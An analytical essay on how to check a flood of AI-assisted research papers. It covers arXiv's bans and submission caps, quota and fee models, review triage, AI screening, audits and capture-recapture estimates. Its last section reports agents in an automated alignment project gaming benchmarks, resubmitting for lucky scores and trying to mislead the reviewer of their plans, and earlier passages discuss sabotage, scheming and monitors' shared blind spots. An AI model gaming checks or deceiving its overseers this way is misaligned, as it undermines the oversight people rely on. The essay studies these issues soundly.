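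In January 2026 arXiv began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic email address had previously been enough (Gault, 2026). An endorsement is a judgement about a person, so it is weak evidence that a particular paper is right. The requirement may also exclude good work by outsiders. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* reports that AI now lets people without advanced training solve difficult mathematical problems, although professionals often find the resulting papers shallow and hard to understand.

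In May arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a chatbot's comments left in the manuscript. One offence is enough, but a moderator must flag it and a section chair must confirm it, and the author can appeal. After the ban ends, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept the author's papers before arXiv will post them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, wrote in a post quoted by Economist Writing Every Day that the aim was largely to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly.

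The ban targets carelessness, which probably goes along with more serious errors. But an author can avoid the ban by deleting the chatbot's comments and looking up the references, without checking any results. It may also be hard to enforce. If one in 20 arXiv papers had invented references, the rate that Russinovich and colleagues found at NeurIPS 2025, section chairs would have had about 2,000 cases to confirm in September 2026 alone. In *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, Grove quotes a researcher named Richardson, who says authors might take the risk because a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status in fields such as computer science.

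The blogger luispedro objects most strongly to arXiv holding all co-authors equally responsible, because a junior author could lose normal use of arXiv for an entire career over a paper that senior colleagues controlled. luispedro also argues that requiring peer review before posting contradicts the idea of a preprint.

### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. A person can also have no more than three submissions under consideration at once, a limit that The Insider dates to 2024. Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit because moderators have spent time on them, but papers that the author withdraws before publication do not. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it.

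Boboris explains that arXiv set the cap because AI has removed the practical limit on how quickly anyone could produce independent papers. Moderators used to restrict the few people who were well above that limit. The cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv also blames the surge on thin, narrow papers and on authors who divide one study into several articles. Gault quotes arXiv's Thomas Dietterich as saying that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

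Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, replies that under the cap, how much science enters the record each month depends on moderators' time rather than on how much research is being done. People who use AI well can now get from one question to the next in days, so they reach the limit first. She would rather have arXiv check submissions with AI and fast-track papers that link their claims to data and code.

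She also argues that the cap mostly misses the authors who cause the problem. People at paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale, can take turns uploading, while a student posting several thesis chapters may have nobody to share the task with. Because rejected submissions count toward the cap, authors may hold back unusual work that a moderator might turn down. She considers sharing negative results and small pieces of work in progress a main purpose of preprints, and arXiv's preference for complete, polished papers discourages this.

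Her point about paper mills is convincing, and honest authors can use the same loophole. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. The cap therefore seems a modest burden for most honest authors. A group with three finished papers can ask a second member to upload one, and a lone author has to wait until the next month to submit the third. Her claim about the pace of science is less convincing, because the cap applies to each submitter, so the total can keep growing as more people submit.

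Submissions still reached a record in October, Times Higher Education reported. But the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent that month, compared with an average of about 3.5 percent a month over the previous year, so the cap of two papers a month per person may have slowed growth slightly. One month is too little to tell, since submissions vary from month to month. If the cap had little effect, it may be because few people were submitting more than two papers a month, or because those who were had their co-authors upload the rest.

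Even an effective cap may only delay the problem. Suppose that 5 percent of submitters send six papers a month and everyone else sends one. A cap of two papers a month would reduce submissions by 16 percent if nobody evaded it. If submissions then grew by 51 percent a year, as they did up to September, they would return to their earlier level in about five months.

arXiv's moderators do not referee papers, so its cap on submissions can reduce undetected errors only if people rely on fewer papers or authors choose better ones to submit. arXiv hopes that authors will submit only their best work.

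### Why a quota could improve the choice

*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) models an author who has M finished manuscripts but may submit only K of them. Each submission uses a slot that another manuscript could have had, so the author submits the K that seem most valuable. If AI helps the author write one more manuscript, the new one either replaces a weaker one in the selection or is not submitted. Having more manuscripts therefore cannot make the selection worse, even if most of the new ones are poor.

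If manuscript values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of the submitted papers is expected to be

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))

With two slots, this gives an average of 0.70 for an author with four manuscripts, 0.86 for one with ten and 0.96 for one with forty. Without a quota, the author would submit everything and the average would be 0.5.

Under a limit on submissions, authors need to know only which of their papers are better, not how good each one is. They are poor judges of how good their papers are. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which the median author gave their paper a 70 percent chance of acceptance, when only about 25 percent of papers were accepted. But when authors at the ICML conference ranked their own papers, the rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

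However, the paper an author values most is not necessarily the one with the fewest errors. Authors presumably fix the serious errors they know about, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they have missed, and some of these make a result look more impressive. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each of an author's ten manuscripts has a 10 percent chance of such an error, and that a flawed result always looks better than a sound one. The author submits the two that look best. On average, 46 percent of the submitted papers are then flawed, and the quota excludes 80 percent of the papers but only about 8 percent of the errors. If errors have no effect on how good a paper looks, the quota excludes 80 percent of both. Which case is closer to the truth is an empirical question that cannot be settled with rankings that predict citations, because a false result can attract citations too.

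A monthly cap also puts less pressure on authors to choose among their papers than the model implies. An author who leaves out a weak paper in October can submit it in November. arXiv's cap allows 24 papers a year, so only authors who want to upload more than that have to give one up. Lawford acknowledges that the gains may be smaller when authors submit papers one after another.

### Quotas compared with fees

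A journal could charge for each submission instead. Lawford compares a fee with a quota when both bring in the same expected number of papers. Suppose each author has ten manuscripts and submits an average of two. If the fee affects everyone equally, authors submit only papers worth more than 0.8, and the average submission is worth 0.90, compared with 0.86 under a quota of two. The fee does better because an author with four excellent papers can submit all four, and an author with none submits none.

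Fees do not affect everyone equally, though. Suppose half the authors can easily afford the fee and submit anything above 0.65, while the other half submit only papers above 0.95. The first group submits 3.5 papers each on average and the second only 0.5. The average value falls to 0.84, which is lower than under the quota.

In general, the quota does at least as well as the fee if

σ² + 2γ ≥ K(M − K) / (M²(M + 1))

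Here σ² is the variance between authors in how selective the fee makes them, and γ is the covariance between that selectivity and the usual quality of their work. The fee does worse if it deters strong researchers most, which makes γ positive, and better if it mainly deters weak researchers, which makes γ negative. In the example, usual quality is the same for everyone, σ² is 0.0225 and the right-hand side is about 0.0145.

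In a simple version of the model, with the same ten manuscripts and two slots, the quota does better than the fee when the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee is more than about 15 percent of its average. The difference between a well-funded laboratory and a doctoral student paying out of pocket is probably much larger than that.

As manuscripts become more abundant, a submission fee has to keep rising to hold the number of submissions constant, and this can exclude some authors altogether. Suppose half the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the other half, and the fee is set to keep submissions at an average of two per author. Once every author has eight manuscripts, the more sensitive half submit nothing. This result assumes that a paper's value has an upper limit. Without one, those authors would still occasionally submit an exceptional paper.

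Lawford lists several quotas that journals and conferences have introduced or announced. According to Leiter Reports' *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period?* (2026), the philosophy journals *Mind* and *Philosophical Review* have stricter ones. The table shows how much the quotas differ.

| Venue | Limit | Whose submissions count | Most papers per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
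| arXiv | Two per month, three active at once | The person who uploads the paper | 24 |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first-round submissions in any 24 months | Each author | 4 on average |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (from January 2027) | Three per calendar year, with no more than two desk rejections | Every listed author | 3 |
| *Mind* and *Philosophical Review* | One in 12 months | The corresponding author | 1 |

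A submission quota that counts each paper against every author prevents co-authors from avoiding the limit by taking turns submitting, but it may discourage collaboration. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has adopted a quota with a more elaborate rule for co-authored papers. Before then, its submissions had tripled in a year, and many people had sent four to six papers within a week or two.

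*California Management Review* had submission caps too, but found them insufficient and introduced a fee in September 2026. Lawford thinks combining the two may have some merit, since a fee discourages marginal papers and a cap stops any one author from sending too many. Neither measure controls how many people submit.

### A voluntary lottery

In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) consider letting authors enter their papers in a lottery that rejects some of them at random before review. Reviewers would then have fewer papers to read and could judge the rest more accurately. Tang and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment about cooperation, not a policy proposal.

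In their model, each paper has a true quality, and reviewers give it a score that equals this quality plus some random noise. The conference accepts the papers with the highest scores. The noise depends on the reviewers' load:

noise = σ × w^β

Here σ is the noise when reviewers read every submission, w is the share of submissions that survive the lottery, and β measures how strongly reviewers' workload affects their accuracy. The paper's main examples use β = 8. With that value, if all papers entered a lottery that rejected 10 percent of them, w would be 0.9 and the noise would fall by 57 percent.

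That is a very strong effect. In the worked example, turning away 10 percent of the papers gives reviewers 11 percent more time for each remaining paper but reduces the miss rate only from 90.5 to 89.5 percent. Noise in scores is a different quantity, but it would be surprising if time affected it so much more. Tang and colleagues find some support for their formula in ICLR data but say they have too few data to calibrate it precisely. They also mention that NeurIPS committees disagreed as often in 2021 as in an earlier experiment, despite five times as many submissions. NeurIPS had also recruited more reviewers, so the load on each may have changed much less. If reviewers' accuracy depends only weakly on their load, a lottery that every paper enters turns away good papers and makes review of the rest only slightly more accurate.

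The lottery works better if only weak papers enter. Weak papers take up reviewers' time but have little chance of acceptance, so rejecting some at random does almost no harm. The best rule is therefore to enter every paper below a certain quality and no others.

Authors who cared only about their own publications would have little reason to enter. In the model, authors also care about the quality of the literature they read. Voluntary entry achieves almost none of the possible improvement when nine tenths of their motivation is private, but more than 80 percent when only one tenth is. People who flood journals with AI-generated papers are probably among the more selfish authors, so they would be the least likely to enter.

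A lottery also requires more self-knowledge than a quota, because authors have to judge whether a paper falls below a fixed standard, not just whether it is better than their other papers. If the median author expects a 70 percent chance of acceptance when the real figure is 25 percent, many weak papers would stay out of the lottery.

In this model, even a successful lottery would not reduce the number of published papers, because the conference fills the same number of places. Undetected errors would fall only if the accepted papers had fewer errors or if reviewers used the extra time to find more errors. The model represents quality as a single number, so it does not show whether either would happen.

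### Papers that appear elsewhere

These measures reduce undetected errors only if people do not rely on the excluded papers. In the worked example, turning away half the papers at random left 409 undetected errors. If the excluded papers appeared online without review and people used them just as much, their 500 errors would bring the total to 909, slightly more than the 905 with no limit. In that case, the rule that excluded the worse half would do even worse, with a total of 955, because reviewers would spend all their time on the papers with fewer errors.

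Some limits are meant to send papers elsewhere. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that this was partly to encourage authors to distribute their work in other ways. RMF24 describes a new site, Hexagon, that collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" which researchers still have to verify and understand. A clear label like this may help, because readers then know that nobody has checked the paper.

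Large producers of research don't need a repository. At two a month, one person would have needed 30 years to upload OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts to arXiv, but the company published them itself, without peer review. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them because of errors.

These rules have even less reach over research that a company keeps to itself. An AI developer's agents could write any number of internal papers on whether the next system is safe, and only the developer could limit them. It could set a quota, such as letting each group of agents submit only its two best results for human review. But a quota improves the selection only if authors can tell which of their papers are better and submit those. Agents trained on human approval may instead submit the results that people find most convincing, including those with errors that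 people tend to miss.

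## Choosing what to check first

Caps and fees reduce the number of papers to review, but there are often still more than reviewers can check properly. In the worked example the papers looked alike, so it hardly mattered which ones reviewers read. Real papers differ in how likely they are to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how hard the error would be to find. An editor who can estimate these differences, even roughly, can prevent more harm with the same number of reviewer hours.

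### Harm prevented per hour

A check prevents harm only if the paper contains an error and the reviewer finds it. The expected harm that a check prevents is therefore the chance of an error, times the harm it would do if missed, times the catch rate. Because hours are scarce, the editor should compare papers by the harm that each hour prevents:

score = (chance of error × harm if missed × catch rate) / hours needed

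The editor then works down the list from the highest score, so that no reviewer hour would prevent more harm if moved to an unread paper. If a reviewer instead spent an hour on a paper that scores 0.03 while one that scores 0.12 went unread, moving that hour to the unread paper would prevent 0.09 more units of harm.

| Paper | Chance of error | Harm if missed | Catch rate | Hours needed | Harm prevented | Score |
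|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| B | 0.05 | 20 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

*Invented figures. Harm is in arbitrary units.*

Paper B comes first because an error in it would do 20 times as much harm as one in A, even though B is the least likely to be wrong. Checking C would prevent as much harm as checking B but take four times as long. An editor who ranked the papers only by their chance of error would start with A and prevent 0.18 units of harm in the first five hours instead of 0.6.

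With few papers, following the ranking can leave hours unused. An editor with 25 hours would check B and then A, leaving 15 hours, too few to check C. Checking B and C would use all 25 hours and prevent 1.2 units of harm instead of 0.78. The leftover hours matter much less when there are thousands of papers.

Reviewers can also vary how long they spend on each paper, so the editor should give each additional hour to the paper where it would prevent the most harm. On the worked example's curve, where five hours of review catch 63 percent of errors, B should get about six hours before A gets any. After that, the editor should split any further time equally between them.

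An error in a shared method can do far more harm than one in a single result. Suppose 50 papers use the same benchmark, and a flaw in it would do one unit of harm in each. If the benchmark has a 5 percent chance of having the flaw, and five hours of review would catch it 60 percent of the time, the benchmark scores 0.3, higher than any paper in the table.

A paper with a low score may be unsafe to use. If reviewers would catch only 1 percent of a paper's errors, the paper ranks near the bottom however dangerous those errors are, because reviewing it would achieve little. A developer could still prevent the harm by leaving the paper out of its safety assessment.

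### When nobody can estimate the harm

Editors may know roughly how often a certain kind of paper is wrong but not who will use it. Leaving harm out of the formula assumes that every error does equal harm. Paper A then scores 0.036, B scores 0.006 and C scores 0.003, so A replaces B at the top.

A rough comparison is often enough to avoid this. B outranks A as long as an error in B would do more than six times as much harm as one in A, so an editor who thinks the ratio is between 10 and 100 doesn't need a better estimate.

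If the harm could be either small or very large, the editor should use its average rather than its most likely value. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that nobody will use B for anything important, so that an error would do one unit of harm, and a 10 percent chance that an error would do 200 units. The average is 20.9 units, so B still comes first, whereas using the most likely value of one unit would put it after A.

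Sometimes the size of the harm doesn't affect the order. If several papers support the same decision to deploy an AI system, the harm from a wrong decision multiplies every paper's score equally, even if nobody can estimate that harm. The editor only needs to estimate how likely an error in each paper is to change the decision. A paper whose failure would reverse the decision 50 percent of the time should count ten times as much as one whose failure would reverse it 5 percent of the time.

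If even that is impossible, the editor can set aside some hours to check papers chosen at random. This is somewhat less efficient if the estimates are good, but it protects against systematic errors in them, such as consistently treating theoretical work as harmless.

### AI screening before human reading

AI checkers are cheap enough to run on every paper, so a journal could use them to choose which papers human reviewers read. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 papers are flawed, and that a checker flags 70 percent of the flawed papers and 10 percent of the sound ones. It flags 700 flawed papers and 900 sound ones. Reviewers then read 1,600 papers instead of 10,000, and 300 flawed papers get no human check.

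Reviewers catch many more errors by concentrating on the flagged papers than by reading everything quickly. With 5,000 hours, they can spend just over three hours on each flagged paper, which is enough to catch 46 percent of its errors according to the curve in the worked example. If each flawed paper has one error, they catch about 325 errors, compared with 95 if they spend half an hour on every paper.

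A journal can use the screen's result in the ranking rule as a new estimate of the chance of error. In this example, 44 percent of flagged papers are flawed, compared with 3.6 percent of the others, so a flagged paper scores about 12 times as high as an otherwise similar unflagged one. But an unflagged paper should still come first if its errors would do 20 times as much harm, so a journal should not use the screen to rule out reading unflagged papers.

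A second checker will find fewer of the 300 missed papers if it shares the first checker's blind spots. One that also caught 70 percent of errors, independently of the first, would find 210 of these papers, while one with most of the same blind spots might find only 60. If the checker with shared blind spots also flagged 10 percent of the 8,100 sound papers that had passed the first, people would have 810 more false alarms to dismiss.

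A different type of checker may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, score work against written criteria. Their errors were correlated, and running one kind after the other improved the results only slightly. The language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. The comparison included only two decision models, which is too few to judge the whole class.

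More accurate checkers may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that harder questions explained little of the trend. Both studies predate the models that now check papers. If the trend has continued, upgrading every checker would reduce missed errors but make a second checker less useful.

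*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends looking for shared mistakes by testing judges on a small set of trusted examples before using them on new data. The same examples can show which way of combining the judges' votes works best. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons in that study, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. For a journal, the trusted examples could be papers with errors that experts have already confirmed.

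If authors had already used the journal's checker to correct their papers, it would miss all 300 remaining flawed papers and flag only sound ones. Reviewers who read every flagged paper would find nothing wrong, and an editor might conclude that the literature had no errors.

### Random audits

An editor can test whether papers that passed a screen are sound by having experts thoroughly check a random sample. If 1 percent of the papers were flawed, a sample of 300 would contain no flawed papers only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). If the experts find no errors in 300 papers, the editor can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent are flawed.

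In a field with 10,000 papers, an upper limit of 1 percent still allows for 100 flawed papers. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of papers audited, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take an audit of about 3,000 papers. At five hours each, that is 15,000 hours, three times the yearly capacity in the worked example. Even the 300-paper audit needed for a 1 percent limit would take 1,500 hours.

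These limits also assume that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 30 percent, about the rate of human reviewers in controlled trials, finding no errors in 300 papers is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.3 percent, or about 330 flawed papers. If auditors cannot detect a certain type of error at all, checking more papers will not help them estimate how common it is.

Audits measure common problems better than rare ones. In the worked example, where a tenth of the papers are flawed, auditors who spent five hours on each of 300 papers would find about 19 errors. Dividing by their catch rate of 63 percent gives 30 flawed papers in the sample, or 10 percent. Allowing for chance, the true rate would probably lie between 6 and 16 percent. That range is narrow enough for readers to judge roughly how much to discount what they read.

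The calculation needs a catch rate, which auditors may not know. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) studies how to estimate a defect rate when inspectors miss some defects and nobody records which defects more than one of them found. Its method requires data from several inspected items. Records of which defects both inspectors found provide more information, so an audit that assigns two people to each paper should keep each person's list of errors.

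### Estimating what remains from two reviewers' overlap

Suppose that two reviewers read the same papers separately. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first's 30, or 40 percent. If that is also the second reviewer's catch rate for errors in general, the 20 errors on the second list are 40 percent of the total, so there are 50. In general,

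estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

The two lists together contain 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different errors, which leaves an estimated 12 that neither reviewer found.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, and later see how many animals in a second catch have marks. The method assumes that being in the first catch makes an animal no more likely to be in the second. Likewise, an error found by one reviewer must be no easier for the other to find than any other error.

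Reviewers who tend to notice the same errors violate this assumption. Suppose the papers contain 100 errors. If one reviewer found 30 and the other found 20 independently, they would have about six in common, and the formula would give the correct total of 100. If they have 12 in common because both notice the easy errors, the formula gives 50. Together they have found 38 errors, so the formula implies that 12 remain undetected when there are actually 62.

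In the example, a correlation of only 0.33 between what the two reviewers catch halves the estimate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average correlation of 0.21 between AI judges' errors, which would reduce the estimate from 100 to about 61. Judging short texts is quite different from finding errors in papers, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an estimate based on two AI checkers could seriously understate what they have missed. A person and an AI checker may be a better pair. If reviewers specialise, with one reading the statistics and the other the theory, they find fewer errors in common and the formula overestimates the total.

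*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on eight software requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read each document separately. Briand and colleagues combined the readers' findings to form teams of every size from two to six, then compared the estimates from six formulas with the true number of defects.

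The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas met the researchers' standard of a typical error of at most 20 percent and no extreme values. The formula they recommended, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, was typically 27 percent too low with three inspectors. Another formula once gave 15 times the true number. The estimates were more accurate with four or more inspectors, but few journals can find four reviewers for a paper.

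Two reviewers may still be enough for the simpler decision of whether to check a paper again. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, simulated inspections of computer code and tested whether the estimates led to the right choice about reinspection. A formula that allowed for inspectors of different ability did better than never reinspecting, and worked well when its assumptions held. This is compatible with the less favourable results on real documents, because an estimate can be too inaccurate to give the number of errors but accurate enough to show that a paper needs another check.

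Capture-recapture estimates can be too high as well as too low. Walia and Carver (2008) used requirements documents from a university course in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, where the defects were students' own mistakes. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Editors would therefore need to test the method on research papers before using it on them, since an adjustment that worked for software documents could make the estimate worse.

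Planting errors, which Mills proposed for software in 1972, is another way to estimate the total. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 80 percent, so if they also find 40 natural errors, the estimated total of natural errors is 50. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and others later objected that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. If reviewers catch only half of the natural errors, there are 80, and they have missed 40 instead of ten.

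Litvak suggests correcting for how hard errors are to find, separately for each type of error. If an AI checker catches only 10 percent of planted errors of one type, finding six natural errors of that type would imply that there are about 60. This could help reveal common types of error that checkers rarely find. But as he points out, the correction fails for types of error that no system can find, because finding none is then consistent with any number being present.

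User reports can show how much the unfound errors matter. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates this probability by dividing the number of bugs that appear exactly once in a sample of user encounters by the size of the sample. If seven bugs appear once in 25 encounters, the estimate is 28 percent. A large number of bugs that appear only once suggests that many others remain unfound.

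In one test with 20 invented bugs that were all equally common, the average estimate from samples of 25 was 29 percent, slightly above the true average of 28 percent. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 percent of the samples, so it works as an upper limit on average but is unreliable for any single sample. The test used invented bugs because real bug reports do not show how many users encountered each bug. Research has the same difficulty and a worse one, because readers can rely on a false result without noticing the error.

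### Evaluating the process behind a paper

All these methods require people to read papers. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating an output in this way from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a person could evaluate a string theory textbook directly by working through its claims, or evaluate the process behind it by considering its authors' reputations and how other experts reviewed it.

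Most judgements about a piece of work rely both on examining it and on trusting whoever produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager who reviews an employee's code. The review may catch innocent mistakes but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden, so it is sufficient only if the manager also has reason to trust the employee. Colleagues usually have reasons to trust one another, such as a record of honest effort. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI agent, so they may need to examine its papers more closely than a colleague's.

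Evaluating the process is attractive because the time it takes does not grow with each additional paper. If 500 hours of testing could establish how reliable an AI system's research is, that would be three minutes per paper for 10,000 papers. But a mistake in the evaluation would affect every paper the system wrote, and a new version of the system might need a new evaluation.

The tests on easier tasks that Carlsmith recommends provide one kind of evidence about the process. Researchers can also try to examine an AI system's internal workings. With very strong tools, they could learn that a system was trying its best even if they could not judge the result, and weaker tools might still rule out some forms of deception. A system that tries its best can still get the wrong result, so this evidence is more useful against deliberate sabotage than against honest mistakes.

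Another option is to train a system to imitate a trusted researcher closely enough that people can trust it on questions they cannot judge. Carlsmith considers it a very open question whether this would work. Like the tests on easier tasks, this method would not be reliable if the system were scheming.

### Condensing many papers into a few

People could also read less if AI agents summarised what a large body of research had found. Bowkis and colleagues propose *compactification*, in which an agent periodically produces a few new research outputs that capture what the field has learned. The agent could design a new experiment or argument that conveys the main findings more directly than a selection of the most important existing papers would.

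They also propose a way to score the condensed version. A separate agent reads only that version and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The score is higher when its predictions are more accurate, and developers could train agents to raise the score. If an agent condensed 10,000 papers into 20, reviewers with 5,000 hours could spend 250 hours on each and would have far fewer connections to trace.

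The score measures whether the condensed version preserves the original conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true. If most of the papers share a false assumption, a version that repeats it may still score well. The predicting agent may also understand things that people do not, especially if it shares training with the agent that wrote the condensed version. A high score would then not show that human reviewers could follow the argument.

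Bowkis and colleagues list the idea as future research and report no test of it. One way to test it would be to plant errors in a collection of papers and see whether reviewers find more of them by reading the condensed version than by spending the same time on the originals. For tests of oversight in general, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. The experts' judgement would show whether a method had helped the non-experts reach the right answer.

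Bowkis and colleagues also mention more modest aids, such as requiring agents to point out the important decisions in their work. Reviewers could then check those decisions first, although an agent may not recognise that a decision was important. They expect such aids to be insufficient for the hardest judgements. Breaking a judgement into smaller questions is also limited, because some of the smaller questions still need judgement and existing methods cannot properly combine answers whose errors are correlated.

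### Delegating work with measurable outcomes

Developers could instead give agents only work with measurable results. Anthropic's project on alignment failures, described in August 2026, tested this approach. Five agents at a time worked on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours, trying their methods on a small language model. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, so people had to check the tests instead of every method.

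Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product). A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a flaw in a single test. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know about an additional benchmark that the team held back to check whether the improvement was real.

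The agents' best-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations. Using several benchmarks was important because methods developed against only one did not generalise. The improvements were partial. In sycophancy tests, for example, the full system closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

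The team also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the later version of the paper, does not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

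Agents sometimes tried to exploit this luck. A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and identified cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent had written training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. The team did not report a method from any of these 39 attempts as its result.

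This is good evidence that the safeguards stopped the cheating they found. But 2.4 percent is a minimum, because this monitor also ran on the agents' own model and may share its blind spots. If the monitor caught 70 percent of cases, about 56 attempts would have involved cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the tests.

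The team also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 created the training data. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent in simulated conversations that covered all ten failures, while the released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. This is a strong result for about 2,400 training examples, but the comparison covers only those ten failures and is weak evidence about the model's alignment as a whole.

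A method can also improve the measured outcome while doing damage that nobody measured. The team tested whether each method made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and rejected a method only if the loss was statistically clear, so small losses could pass, as could any loss in other abilities. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

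The later version of the paper is more cautious about what the benchmarks guarantee. It drops "reliably" from the title and no longer contrasts an objective benchmark with a fallible human. This correction is fair, since people choose the benchmarks. Under the ranking rule, reviewers would usually check a benchmark before the methods that agents develop with it.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that researchers can already measure. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. For new failures, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict failures in the next generation of AI systems from failures in earlier ones. They also suggest a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure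 into a realistic test, which agents could use to evaluate their methods.
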